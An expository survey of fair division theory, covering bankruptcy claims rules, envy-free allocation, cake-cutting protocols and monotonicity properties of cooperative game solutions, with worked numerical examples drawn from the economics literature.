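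This is a strong case for the proportional rule, but scale invariance is a stronger requirement than it may seem. As Thomson points out, it requires an estate of a few hundred dollars to be split like one of a few million, which goes beyond switching from dollars to euros. A court might prefer to guarantee everyone a basic amount first. It could, for example, give the widows equal amounts until each has 50, then divide the rest in proportion to their remaining claims. From an estate of 200 they would get 55.6, 66.7 and 77.8. This rule is consistent but not scale invariant.

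Averaging two rules is a more obvious way to compromise, but the result can be inconsistent. The average of equal awards and equal losses gives the widows 33.3, 58.3 and 108.3. Widows 1 and 2 then have 91.7 together, but applying the same average to that amount would give them 22.9 and 68.8. Thomson proved that no weighted average of these two rules for pairs of agents extends consistently to larger groups, unless all the weight is on one rule.

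### Young's theorem

In 1987, Young characterised all the rules that are continuous, consistent and treat equal claims equally. They are the parametric rules, which have the form

xᵢ = f(cᵢ, λ),

where f is continuous in λ, never decreases as λ rises, and goes from 0 to the full claim. All agents have the same λ, and it adjusts until the shares add up to E.

Aumann's vessels illustrate this theorem. The parameter λ is the level of the liquid, and f describes the shape of the vessel for each size of claim. Hourglass-shaped vessels give the Talmud rule. Constrained equal awards uses cylinders of equal width, standing on the same floor, whose heights equal the claims. If we line up the tops of these cylinders instead of the bottoms, we get constrained equal losses. The proportional rule uses vessels of equal height whose widths are proportional to the claims.

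Such rules are consistent because sealing off one vessel doesn't change the level in the others. The harder half of the theorem is that every rule with Young's three properties must work like this. But the theorem allows many different vessel shapes, so someone who accepts all three properties still has to decide how an agent with a claim of 300 should fare against one with a claim of 100.

Without equal treatment, agents with the same claim can have vessels of different shapes or at different heights. If one agent's vessel is entirely below another's, the first agent is paid in full before the second gets anything, which is how a court treats creditors with different priorities. *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods* describes a family of rules that sort agents into priority classes and, within each class, use proportional division or a weighted version of equal awards or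 equal losses.

### When there is more than enough

A joint venture, unlike a bankrupt estate, can be worth more than the total claims on it. Suppose agents put in 100, 200 and 300 and the venture ends up worth 900. Everyone can get back at least what they put in, so the claims become minimums instead of maximums. Three of the rules extend naturally to this case.

| Rule for a deficit | Its extension to a surplus | Shares of 900 |
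|---|---|---|
| Proportional, λcᵢ | The same formula, with λ above 1 | 150, 300, 450 |
| Equal losses, cᵢ − λ | The same formula, with λ below 0 | 200, 300, 400 |
| Equal awards, min(cᵢ, λ) | max(cᵢ, λ) | 300, 300, 300 |

The extension of equal losses divides the surplus equally. The extension of the Talmud rule does the same, since the rule coincides with equal losses when the shortfall is small. The extension of equal awards gives the entire surplus to the agents who put in least until they catch up with the others. Investors would probably not agree to that, but it could be a sensible way to distribute aid among families with different incomes.

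Moulin's four axioms for joint ventures don't settle the choice between equal and proportional sharing. Any three of the axioms leave only these two methods, and any two leave an infinite family of compromises between them.

Claims rules can also help to divide a product whose value isn't proportional to the inputs. Some methods for sharing a joint cost or output are additive, meaning that the shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the separate shares. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, describes how each additive method is equivalent to applying a claims rule to one small slice at a time and adding up the results.

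In the cube pool, for example, the agents' claims are their 1, 2 and 3 units, and we can imagine the pool filling gradually from 0 to 6 units. A claims rule determines how much of each slice comes from each agent, and each agent receives the value that its part of the slice adds. Under constrained equal awards, the first 3 units come equally from all three agents, the next 2 come equally from agents 2 and 3, and the last comes from agent 3 alone. These stages add 27, 98 and 91 to the pool's value. Agent 1 therefore gets 9, agent 2 gets 9 + 49 = 58, and agent 3 gets 9 + 49 + 91 = 149.

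| Claims rule applied to the cube pool | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| Constrained equal awards | 9 | 58 | 149 |
| Constrained equal losses | 63 | 76 | 77 |
| Talmud | 42.75 | 73 | 100.25 |
| Payment in order of arrival, averaged | 40 | 74 | 102 |

The bottom row is the Shapley value of the pool. The Talmud rule comes close to it, but constrained equal awards gives agent 1 less than a quarter as much, because agent 1's only unit is added early, when each unit contributes little. If the 216 were a cost instead of a benefit, the same rule would favor agent 1 the most. Moulin calls this way of dividing a cost serial cost sharing.

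### Where the claims come from

The obvious objection to this approach is that it takes the claims as given. Once the claims are set at 100, 200 and 300, somebody has already decided the most contentious question, which is what each agent has a right to. Grabisch quotes a medieval problem in which four sons each produce a will from their father, leaving them all of his estate, half, a third and a quarter respectively. The theory can be used to divide the estate once we accept these claims, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether a will is forged.

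The choice of rule affects how much an agent can gain by exaggerating its claim. Suppose widow 1 claims 300 instead of 100 when the estate is 200. Her share rises from 33.3 to 75 under the proportional rule and from 50 to 66.7 under the Talmud rule, but stays at 66.7 under constrained equal awards. Under constrained equal awards, an agent can gain by exaggerating only if its true claim would have been met in full. Agents therefore have no reason to lie under this rule if their claims are needs and they have no use for more than they need.

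Moulin says that claims may represent needs, demands or liabilities. This makes the model widely applicable, but it also weakens the idea that the numbers alone should determine the shares. If three patients need 100, 200 and 300 grams of a medicine, and anything less than a full dose is useless, all four rules waste a supply of 200 grams. Nobody gets a full dose. Debts of the same sizes can be partly repaid without this problem. Adding more information to the model partly addresses the difficulty. Thomson reports that Marek Kaminski extended Young's theorem to agents who differ in their preferences or utility functions instead of only in the size of their claims.

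Defenders can also point to cases where claims come from an independent record. Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2016), in *Fair Allocation of Disputed Properties*, consider a river that can't meet everyone's normal demand during a drought, where each user's claim is the water it used in a base year. For greenhouse gas emissions, the claims are energy consumption in a base year. Records like these are hard to fake afterwards, but they don't make the claims just, because a country that burned a lot of fuel in the base year gets a larger claim than one too poor to do so.

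Ju and Moreno-Ternero note that the main proposals for emission rights also differ over the rule. They associate equal rights per person with equal division, the polluter-pays principle with proportional division, and equal burdens with equal sacrifice. A poor country could therefore accept the recorded claims and still argue for constrained equal awards, a rule that limits how much a large claim is worth when rights are scarce.

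In Ju and Moreno-Ternero's model, claims determine only each agent's initial rights, which the agents can then trade. A farmer with rights to more water than he needs can sell some to a town. Whether the initial rights were fair depends partly on what everyone ends up with after trading, so Ju and Moreno-Ternero test the final allocation by comparing what different agents receive or sacrifice. Their main results single out constrained equal awards, constrained equal losses and the proportional rule as the rules for assigning rights that can pass these tests.

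## Give no agent a reason to prefer another's share

Creditors all want money, so a court can divide it among them without asking about their tastes. Heirs to an estate of farmland and woodland may value the two differently, and then some divisions will suit all of them better than equal parts of each. Between 1967 and the mid-1970s, the economists Duncan Foley, Serge-Christophe Kolm and Hal Varian developed an account of fairness for agents who have equal rights to goods but value them differently. In their account, each agent judges the division by its own preferences, so nobody has to decide whether an acre of woodland means more to one heir than to another.

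A central requirement of fair division is no envy, meaning that no agent prefers another agent's share to its own. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, credits Foley with making the idea known in 1967, although the economist Jan Tinbergen had written about it in 1953. In this technical sense, an agent is envious if it would rather have another's share, even if it bears the other no ill will.

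### Four tests of a division

Write uᵢ(x) for the value that agent i puts on a bundle x, and xᵢ for i's own share. Suppose for now that values are additive, so a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Four tests are common:

- No envy: uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ) for all agents i and j.
- Proportionality: each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of the whole, by its own measure.
- Equitability: all agents get the same fraction of the whole, each by its own measure.
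- Egalitarian equivalence: there is one reference bundle z such that every agent is indifferent between its share and z. There need not be enough goods for everyone to have z at once.

No envy implies proportionality. The n shares add up to the whole, so if an agent values none of them above its own, it must value its own at 1/n of the whole or more. No rule can guarantee more than this to an agent that knows nothing about the others, because they might all have exactly the same values as it does, and then somebody must get 1/n or less (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2019, *Guarantees in Fair Division*).

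An equitable division of additive goods is always egalitarian equivalent. If every agent values its share at 40% of the whole, each is indifferent between that share and a bundle containing 40% of every good, so that bundle can serve as the reference for everyone.

### Equal budgets and common prices

The equal-income market allocation is what agents buy when each has the same number of tokens, which have no other use, and prices are set so that together they want to buy exactly what is available. Thomson notes that such prices exist if agents always want more and like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes.

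Nobody envies anyone in this market, because every agent could have afforded every other agent's bundle and chose its own. The allocation is also efficient. Suppose another division made some agent better off and nobody worse off. That agent's new bundle must cost more than its budget, or it would have bought that bundle. Every other agent's new bundle must cost at least its budget, or it could have bought that bundle and had tokens left for more. Together, the new bundles would cost more than all the tokens, which is impossible because they contain the same goods as before, and those cost exactly that much.

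More than one division can pass the tests when, for example, agents A, B and C share a kilogram of rice and a kilogram of beans. A values only rice, C only beans, and B both equally. If each agent has one token to spend, the price is 1.5 tokens per kilogram of either good. A buys 2/3 kg of rice, C buys 2/3 kg of beans, and B spends its token on the remaining 1/3 kg of each.

| Division | A | B | C | Proportional | No envy | Equitable | Egalitarian equivalent |
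|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 2/3 of the rice | 1/3 of each | 2/3 of the beans | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Halves | 1/2 of the rice | 1/2 of each | 1/2 of the beans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beans to C | 1/3 of the rice | 2/3 of the rice | All the beans | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nothing for A | Nothing | All the rice | All the beans | No | No | No | Yes |

All four divisions are efficient, since each good goes only to agents who want it. In the market division, B gets a third of the whole by its own measure, while A and C each get two thirds by theirs. Splitting each good in half gives every agent half of the whole by its own measure, and half of each good is a common reference bundle.

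These two divisions are the extremes that no envy allows. If B got more than 1 kg in total, it would have over half of one of the goods, and A or C would envy it. If B got less than 2/3 kg, it would envy A or C.

B did nothing wrong by liking both foods, yet the market gives B the smallest fraction of the whole, which is an argument for the halves division. The argument for the market is that A and C don't need B to get their market shares. If each agent started with a third of each good, A could swap its beans for C's rice, and both would have 2/3 kg of the food they like. Under the halves division they get 1/2 kg each, so they could object as a pair. Whether the objection counts depends on what B has an equal right to. If B has an equal right only to the goods, a third of each is enough, and the market provides that. If the right also covers part of the benefit that comes from A and C having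 different tastes, B should get more.

The last row shows why egalitarian equivalence is too weak by itself. A gets nothing, yet the division satisfies the criterion because each agent is indifferent between its own share and a kilogram of beans. Requiring the reference bundle to contain the goods in the same proportions as the whole stock rules this out and guarantees that nobody does worse than with an equal part of everything. But Thomson shows that with three agents, a division that meets this requirement can still give one agent more of every good than another. Egalitarian equivalence remains popular partly because some versions let everyone gain when there is more to share, a property that is hard to combine with no envy and efficiency.

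Equal starting shares aren't enough to prevent envy if agents trade without common prices. Suppose D, which also values only beans, replaces B, and everyone starts with a third of each good. A swaps its beans for C's rice, and D gives A its rice for nothing because it has no use for it. Every trade is voluntary and the result is efficient, but D envies C, which has 2/3 kg of beans while D has 1/3 kg. In the market, C and D would each get half the beans.

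### The product of the agents' values

With additive values, the equal-income market allocation also maximises the product of the agents' values. It is therefore the Nash bargaining solution when everyone gets nothing without an agreement.

To prove this, give each agent one token and let uᵢ be the value of what agent i buys. The agent spends its token only on goods that give it the most value per token, which is uᵢ. Any other bundle is therefore worth at most uᵢ times its price. If wᵢ is what i would get in some other division, wᵢ/uᵢ is at most the price of i's new bundle. These prices add up to n, so

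Σ wᵢ/uᵢ ≤ n.

The average ratio is at most 1. The product of positive numbers whose average is at most 1 is also at most 1, so the other division can't have a larger product. For example, going from the market to halves multiplies the values of A, B and C by 3/4, 3/2 and 3/4. These ratios average 1, and the product of the values falls to 27/32 of what it was.

Maximizing the product does not require comparing the agents' values, because the Nash solution is scale invariant and the market allocation depends only on how each agent ranks the bundles. The halves division is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, since each agent gets half of the most it could gain.

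The choice between such divisions matters most when there are few agents. With a continuum of agents whose tastes vary smoothly, the market allocation is typically the only one that is both efficient and envy-free.

### Cakes

A cake is a good whose parts differ, such as land or time on a shared machine. Mathematicians represent it as the interval from 0 to 1, and an agent's value for a piece is the area under their value curve over that piece. If the cake has a few uniform layers, we can treat each layer as a separate good and use the market. If values vary continuously, maximizing the product of values still gives an efficient division without envy.

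*Cooperation in Dividing the Cake* (Dall'Aglio, Brânzei and Tijs, 2008) reports that if no single point of the cake has any value, the lists of values that the agents can reach form a closed, bounded and convex set. Some division therefore maximises the product of their values. This division is efficient, because any change that helped one agent without hurting another would raise the product.

To show that no agent envies another, let uᵢ be the agents' values in this division and wᵢ their values in another. By convexity, the agents can move a small fraction t of the way from the values uᵢ to the values wᵢ. This changes the logarithm of the product by about t(Σ wᵢ/uᵢ − n), which can't be positive at a maximum, so Σ wᵢ/uᵢ ≤ n, as in the market. Suppose the other division differs only in that j gives its whole share to i. Then j's ratio falls from 1 to 0 and the remaining agents' ratios stay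 at 1, so i's ratio is at most 2. Adding j's share therefore at most doubles i's value, so i doesn't value j's share above its own.

Finding a division without envy is harder than proving that one exists, because the agents' value curves can be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers usually allow a protocol two kinds of questions for an agent: how much a piece is worth to them, and where to cut so that a piece has a given value.

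Two agents can use cut-and-choose, in which one cuts the cake into two pieces that it values equally and the other chooses. A moving knife works with any number of agents if the division only needs to be proportional. The knife passes over the cake until an agent calls "stop" and takes the piece cut so far, and then the rest continue. An agent who calls whenever it values the piece at 1/n of the whole is sure to get that much. But an agent who leaves early may envy someone who gets a bigger piece later.

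John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a protocol that prevents envy among three agents around 1960:

1. Agent 1 cuts the cake into three pieces that it values equally.
2. Agent 2 trims its favourite piece until it is worth the same as its second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. Agent 3 chooses a piece, then agent 2, then agent 1. Agent 2 must take the trimmed piece if agent 3 didn't.
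4. Whichever of agents 2 and 3 didn't get the trimmed piece cuts the trimmings into three parts that it values equally. The one with the trimmed piece chooses first, then agent 1, and the cutter takes the last part.

The fourth step works because agent 1 can't envy the owner of the trimmed piece. Even with all the trimmings, that owner would have only one of the three original pieces, all of which agent 1 values equally.

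Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents*, call this advantage "domination" and use it throughout their protocol. The protocol repeatedly divides part of the remaining cake without creating envy, until one group of agents dominates the rest. That group can then leave, and the others share what remains. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor had found a protocol for any number of agents in 1995, but some value curves could make it take arbitrarily long, even with four agents. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (2015) gives a protocol that needs at most 203 cuts for four agents. The 2016 protocol has a limit for every number of agents, whatever their values.

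The limit is so high that Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider the protocol useless in practice. The protocol can stop early, with some cake left over, once everyone has at least 1/n of the cake and nobody envies anyone. Even stopping early can take up to n³(n²)ⁿ questions, or about 4.2 million for four agents. The known lower bound on the number of questions needed to divide the whole cake without envy grows only as n², so it did not rule out a much faster method.

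Agents who divide land or time usually want one connected piece each. Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall independently proved in 1980 that an envy-free division into connected pieces exists if nobody prefers an empty piece. *Envy-free cake division without assuming the players prefer nonempty pieces* (Meunier and Zerbib, 2018) drops that condition when the number of agents is four or a prime, which helps if part of the cake is burnt and some agents would rather have nothing than a burnt piece. *How to Cut a Cake Fairly* (2020) extends the original theorem to groups, such as basketball players who must form games of ten and give each game a time slot.

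But Stromquist later showed that with three or more agents, no finite protocol can always find connected pieces that are exactly envy-free. Approximate division is still possible. If each agent first marks the cake into intervals it values at a thousandth of the whole, the marks describe the agents' values closely enough to compute connected pieces where no agent values another's piece above its own by more than a few thousandths of the whole cake.

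### When equal values cause envy

Barbanel and Brams (2011), in *Two-Person Cake-Cutting*, show that under mild conditions two agents can divide a cake with a finite number of cuts so that the result is efficient, equitable and free of envy. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and one agent values chocolate twice as much as vanilla while the other values vanilla twice as much as chocolate. If each gets its favourite flavour, each receives 2/3 of the cake's value by its own measure.

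Brams, Jones and Klamler (2011), in *N-Person Cake-Cutting*, prove that three agents may have no such division, however many cuts they make. In their example, A and B like the ends of the cake best, and A's preference for the ends is stronger. C likes every part equally. At a point t in the left half, the heights of their value curves are

A: 2 − 4t, B: 3/2 − 2t, C: 1,

and the right half is a mirror image of the left.

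| Division of the cake | A's value | B's value | C's value | Efficient | No envy | Equitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest equal values | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.403 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three cuts, equal values without envy | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal-income market | 0.441 | 0.368 | 0.406 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest total without envy | 0.425 | 0.334 | 0.456 | Yes | Yes | No |

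In the first row, A gets the outer 0.114 at each end, B gets the next strip on each side, up to 0.299 from the edge, and C gets the middle. A values B's strips at 0.435 and its own at 0.403. B's preference for the outer parts is weaker than A's, so B needs wide strips to reach 0.403, and A values those strips more than B does.

No division in this example is efficient, equitable and envy-free. If an equitable division gave everyone less than 0.403, everyone would prefer the first row, so it wouldn't be efficient. No division can give everyone more, because the first row is efficient. An efficient and equitable division must therefore give everyone exactly 0.403. The published proof shows that the first row is efficient and that A envies B, but it doesn't explicitly rule out another division with the same values. Here any such division could differ from the first row only at single points,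 because efficient divisions assign each point by comparing weighted heights of the value curves, and these curves cross only at isolated points.

With three cuts, all the agents can have equal values without envy if each accepts about 4% less than in the first row. Brams and colleagues suggest choosing between equitability and no envy by comparing the total value that each allows. In this example the total is slightly higher with no envy, at 1.216 against 1.209, but they note that other examples favour equitability.

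### Unequal work

The no-envy condition is easiest to defend for goods that nobody in particular produced. If the benefit is money, the condition requires equal shares, no matter who earned the money. In the cube pool with contributions of 1, 1 and 10 units, equal shares would give the agent with ten units less than it could make alone.

We can allow for effort by counting leisure as part of each agent's share. An agent who works longer can then earn more without causing envy, because anyone who wants its pay must also take its working hours. But Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved in 1974 that even then, there may be no efficient division without envy when agents differ in productivity.

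Suppose Nora can produce 20 units of food a day and Ivan can produce 5. A day off is worth 15 units to Nora and 10 to Ivan. It is efficient for Nora to work and Ivan to rest, because Nora produces more food than her day off is worth to her, while Ivan produces less than his is worth to him. (The only other efficient plans make Ivan work for no food, and he would envy Nora.) Nora envies Ivan unless she gets at least 15 units more than he does. Ivan envies Nora if she gets over 10 units more than he does, so no division of the 20 units can prevent envy.

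If Nora gets 12 units more, they envy each other. Two agents who envied each other's shares of a fixed stock of goods could swap. Here, if they swapped, Ivan would do the work and produce 5 units instead of 20.

| How to divide the 20 units | Nora, who works | Ivan, who rests |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns its own time | 20 | 0 |
| Egalitarian equivalent to a day off and 2.5 units | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Egalitarian equivalent to no time off and 15 units | 15 | 5 |
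| Equal shares in the value of everyone's time | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Varian defended a test that the first row passes. Under this test, Ivan may compare himself with Nora only if he also does the work he would need to produce what she did, which would take him four days. Thomson objects that the test gives able people the whole benefit of their ability. That may be fair if they gained the ability through long training, but it is harder to justify if they were born with it.

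In the last row, everyone's time is common property. The two days are worth 20 + 5 = 25 units, so each agent has 12.5 to spend. Ivan buys his day off for 5 and has 7.5 units of food. Nora's day off would cost 20, so she has to work. Her ability now makes her worse off than Ivan, because it raises the price of her free time.

Egalitarian equivalence gives results between these two, but who envies whom depends on the reference bundle. If the bundle includes a full day off, Ivan envies Nora but she doesn't envy him. If it includes no time off, Nora envies Ivan but he doesn't envy her.

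### Outside options

Agents may also own goods before the division begins. For such cases, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1972 comparing trades instead of final shares. No agent should prefer another's trade to its own, given what it started with. Trades at common prices satisfy this condition.

Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2020), in *Fairness and efficiency for allocations with participation constraints*, point out that this comparison can fail when agents can use only a limited amount. Suppose Alice owns 2/3 of a good, Bob owns 1/3, and neither can use more than one unit. If Bob ends up with a full unit, he has gained 2/3 through trade. However unfair that trade is, Alice has no grounds to envy it, because she cannot make the same trade without going to 4/3.

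They start instead from each agent's reservation utility rᵢ, the least that it must get to take part. Agent i's envy of agent j is justified only if j would still take part after swapping shares with i:

uᵢ(xⱼ) > uᵢ(xᵢ) and uⱼ(xᵢ) ≥ rⱼ.

If the swap would push j below its reservation utility, i's envy is not justified. Echenique and colleagues prove that some divisions are efficient, give every agent its reservation utility and cause no justified envy, although some of their results hold only approximately. They also extend the test to exchanges in which several agents pass their shares along.

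In the pool with contributions of 1, 1 and 10, suppose each agent's reservation utility is its stand-alone worth, which is 1, 1 and 1,000 respectively. The agent with ten units could get 1,000 of the 1,728 while the other two get 364 each. The other two would envy that agent, but their envy isn't justified, because a swap would leave it with 364, which is less than its reservation utility.

By itself, however, this test allows far too much, because the less the others have, the easier it is to dismiss their complaints. The large contributor could take 1,726 and leave the others 1 each, since a swap would then leave the large contributor even further below 1,000.

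The market that Echenique and colleagues construct avoids this. It keeps incomes as equal as the reservation utilities allow, so an agent whom others envy gets exactly its reservation utility. In the pool, this gives shares of 1,000, 364 and 364, the same division we get by treating the stand-alone worths as minimum claims and dividing the rest as equally as possible.

The result still depends on which outside options we recognise. If Nora can leave with the 20 units she produces, she must get all of them. Ivan's envy isn't justified, because a swap would give her only a day off, worth 15, which is less than she could get by leaving. If Ivan also has a right to 3 units, Nora can't get her 20, and no division satisfies both. A reservation utility can come from policy as well as from property or bargaining power. A school-choice policy, for example, can guarantee disadvantaged children a minimum,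 and the same test then protects them from others' complaints.

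## Whether anyone may lose when there is more to share

The rules so far divide a benefit of fixed size, but ventures grow, partners find new sources of income, and stocks of goods get bigger. Most people would expect that nobody should lose when there is more to share. Theorists have turned this expectation into several properties of division rules:

- Monotonicity in the total: if v(N) rises and every other coalition's worth stays the same, nobody's share falls.
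- Coalitional monotonicity: if one coalition's worth rises and all other worths stay the same, no member of that coalition gets less.
- Resource monotonicity: if the stock of goods grows, nobody ends up worse off.
- Population monotonicity: if more agents come to share the same stock, nobody who was there before ends up better off.

Thomson derives the last two from solidarity, the principle that when circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible, the agents should all gain or all lose. There is also an argument from incentives. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) point out in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* that an agent who loses from growth has a reason to destroy goods or avoid discovering new ones. Similarly, a team member whose share falls when the team improves has a reason to block the improvement, and an agent who gains from newcomers has a reason to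 invite more of them at the others' expense.

### New options that hurt one side

Under the Nash bargaining solution, an agent can lose when there is more to share, even with only two agents. Suppose both get 0 if they disagree, and the set of feasible payoffs has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 0). The product of the gains is highest at (3/4, 3/4), so each agent gets 0.75. New options then expand the set, so that its corners are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Every earlier payoff pair is still feasible, and each agent's highest possible payoff is still 1. But the product is now highest at (1, 0.7), so agent 2's payoff falls to 0.70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, so each agent's payoff rises from 0.75 to about 0.77.

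A defender of the Nash solution can point out that keeping agent 2 at 0.75 would leave agent 1 with 0.83 instead of 1. Agent 1 would lose 17% so that agent 2 could have 7% more, and the Nash solution compares gains in proportional terms. This is a reasonable defence if the agents' utilities have no common scale. If there is a common scale, the agents can use the egalitarian solution, which would protect agent 2 from losing. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend the egalitarian solution to games in which smaller coalitions matter too, but their extension still depends on comparing one agent's utility with another's.

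### A spare glove

Coalitional monotonicity conflicts with the core. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each own a left glove, agents 3 and 4 each own a right glove, and every matching pair is worth 12. All four together make 24. Then agent 2 finds a spare left glove. This changes the worth of only one coalition, {2, 3, 4}, from 12 to 24.

A core division must now give agent 1 nothing. Agents 3 and 4 could each make 12 with agent 1, so they must get 12 each, which leaves nothing for agent 2 either. If finding a glove must not hurt agent 2, the original division must have given it nothing. The same argument applies to agent 1 if it finds a left glove, and to agents 3 and 4 if they find right ones. The original division must therefore have given all four agents nothing, although they had 24 to share.

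So no rule that always picks from the core, when there is one, can be coalitionally monotonic. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, proved this for five or more agents. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four, and showed that with three agents infinitely many rules have both properties. The worths in the glove example come from Arin (2010), in *Monotonic core solutions*, who also tried requiring monotonicity only where the core permits it, but this weaker requirement doesn't remove the conflict. If agents 3 and 4 had all 24 at the start, agent 2 could not lose from its discovery, and if agents 1 and 2 had it all, agent 4 could not lose from finding a right glove. Both divisions are in the core, but no division protects both agent 2 and agent 4.

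The result doesn't depend on the core shrinking to a single division. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, prove it with a family of games in which some pairs match better than others. Suppose the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} make 12 each, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} make only 8 each. If any three agents learn to make 24 without the fourth, the core allows one of the three at most 4. This agent is different for each group of three, so coalitional monotonicity limits every agent to at most 4 at the start, a total of 16, although the four make 24 together.

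The Shapley value avoids the problem because raising a coalition's worth never lowers its members' marginal contributions. In the glove market, it gives each agent 6 at first. After agent 2's discovery, agent 1 gets 3 and the others get 7 each. But agents 2, 3 and 4 then get 21 in total and could make 24 by leaving.

Michael Maschler, whom Izquierdo and Rafels quote, concluded that anyone who wants a single division in the core must accept some undesirable losses of this kind, and anyone who considers monotonicity essential should sometimes discard the core. A defender of the core can say that agent 2 loses because left gloves are no longer scarce, and that no rule can protect it from competition if the others are free to leave. This seems right if everyone knows about the spare glove. If agent 2 can hide the glove, it will, and the worths used to check the division's stability will be wrong.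 Thomson reports a similar problem in ordinary markets, where Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg found that an agent can end up worse off by starting with more, and so would gain by destroying part of what it owns.

In convex games, nobody has to choose, because the Shapley value is in the core.

### When only the total grows

If only v(N) rises, a core rule can add an equal part of the increase to each share. Every coalition then gets more than before, and could still get only as much by leaving as before. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) shows that a rule can be monotonic in the total, pick from the core whenever the core is nonempty, and treat interchangeable agents equally.

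The nucleolus also lies in the core, but it isn't monotonic in the total. Nimrod Megiddo showed this in 1974 with a nine-agent game, which Britvin and Tarashnina write out in full in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*. When the total rises from 12 to 13, agent 6's share falls.

| Share of each agent | Agents 1, 2, 3 | Agents 4, 5 | Agent 6 | Agents 7, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
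| Total of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total of 13 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 1.89 | 1.11 |

With a total of 12, the largest complaints come from coalitions that are 3 short of their worth, including {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. These three groups contain every agent once, so the nucleolus can use the extra unit to reduce the largest complaint by at most 1/3, and only by giving each group exactly 1/3 more. Agents 1, 2 and 3 then get 1/9 more each. Each of them also forms a pair with agent 4 and another with agent 5, and these six pairs must get 1/3 more too. Agents 4 and 5 must therefore get 2/9 more each, or 4/9 in total. The group {4, 5, 6} gets only 3/9 more, so agent 6 loses 1/9.

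This game has no core, but the same failure can occur in games that have one. Izquierdo and Rafels report that Toru Hokari found it in convex games, which always have a core, with as few as four agents. The version of the nucleolus that compares complaints per member avoids this failure. Sharing an extra unit equally reduces all these complaints by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and everyone gains equally. By Young's theorem, this version still can't be coalitionally monotonic, because it always chooses a division in the core whenever there is one.

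A rule that uses the Shapley value whenever it is in the core, and some other core division when it isn't, can also make an agent lose when the total grows. In an example from Arin, agent 1 can make 4 with any two of three others, and all four together also make 4. The only core division gives agent 1 all of it. If the total for all four doubles to 8, the Shapley value is in the core, but it gives agent 1 only 3.

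In *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010) use a four-player game to identify a class of economic situations where they find monotonicity in the total unappealing.

### More flour and fewer pancakes

When agents divide goods instead of money, an increase in one good can make another good scarcer. Suppose Ana makes bread from 2 kg of flour and 1 litre of milk per batch, and Ben makes pancakes from 1 kg of flour and 2 litres of milk. Each cares only about how many batches they make. With 3 kg of flour and 3 litres of milk, they can make one batch each and use everything.

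Now suppose they have 6 kg of flour. With half of everything, Ana could make 1.5 batches and Ben 0.75. If the rule guarantees them at least this much, each needs 1.5 litres of milk. That uses all the milk, so Ben gets exactly 0.75 batches. Resource monotonicity implies that he had at most 0.75 batches before the extra flour arrived. If the milk had doubled instead, the same argument would limit Ana to 0.75 batches at the start. But it would be inefficient for them to start with at most 0.75 batches each when they could make one each.

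Moulin and Thomson proved in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988) that no efficient, resource-monotonic rule can guarantee every agent a share they value at least as much as an equal part of everything. Nor can such a rule always prevent one agent from getting more of every good than another. An agent who got less of every good would envy the other, so no rule can be efficient, envy-free and resource-monotonic.

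The example also shows the clash with no envy if there are 30 kg of flour and surplus flour still has a tiny value for both agents, which falls as they get more. An efficient division then leaves both with plenty of flour, so they care almost only about milk. Each will envy the other unless they split the milk about equally, which again gives Ben about 0.75 batches.

Weakening the guarantee doesn't solve the problem. Thomson reports that the clash remains even if the rule only has to make every agent as well off as it would be with some tiny fixed percentage of the stock. (The smaller the percentage, the closer the goods must be to perfect complements.)

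There are several ways to respond:

- The equal-income market gives up resource monotonicity. Extra flour makes flour free and doubles the price of milk, so Ben falls from 1 batch to 0.75.
- A version of egalitarian equivalence gives up the guarantee. If the reference bundle always has equal amounts of flour and milk, Ana and Ben always make the same number of batches. Doubling the flour leaves them with one each, although Ana could make 1.5 with half of everything.
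- Giving each agent half of everything and forbidding trade gives up efficiency. They make 0.75 batches each at first.

A defender of the market can say that Ben never had a right to a whole batch. His equal part was always enough for 0.75 of a batch, and he made the rest by trading flour for Ana's milk. Once Ana has plenty of flour, she no longer needs that trade. Thomson is more sympathetic to egalitarian equivalence with a fixed reference mix, because it makes everyone's welfare move in the same direction however the stock changes. This seems the better choice if the agents see themselves as partners who share good and bad luck, but Ana could reasonably object that it gives little weight to flour, which she needs most.

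The market can also leave someone better off when another claimant arrives. Suppose Carl, who wants only flour, joins Ana and Ben when there are 6 kg of flour and 3 litres of milk. Flour and milk now have the same price, Carl buys 3 kg of flour, and Ana and Ben make one batch each. Ana loses half a batch, but Ben gains a quarter of a batch. Thomson reports that no efficient, envy-free rule is population monotonic in general, although the proof needs at least eight agents.

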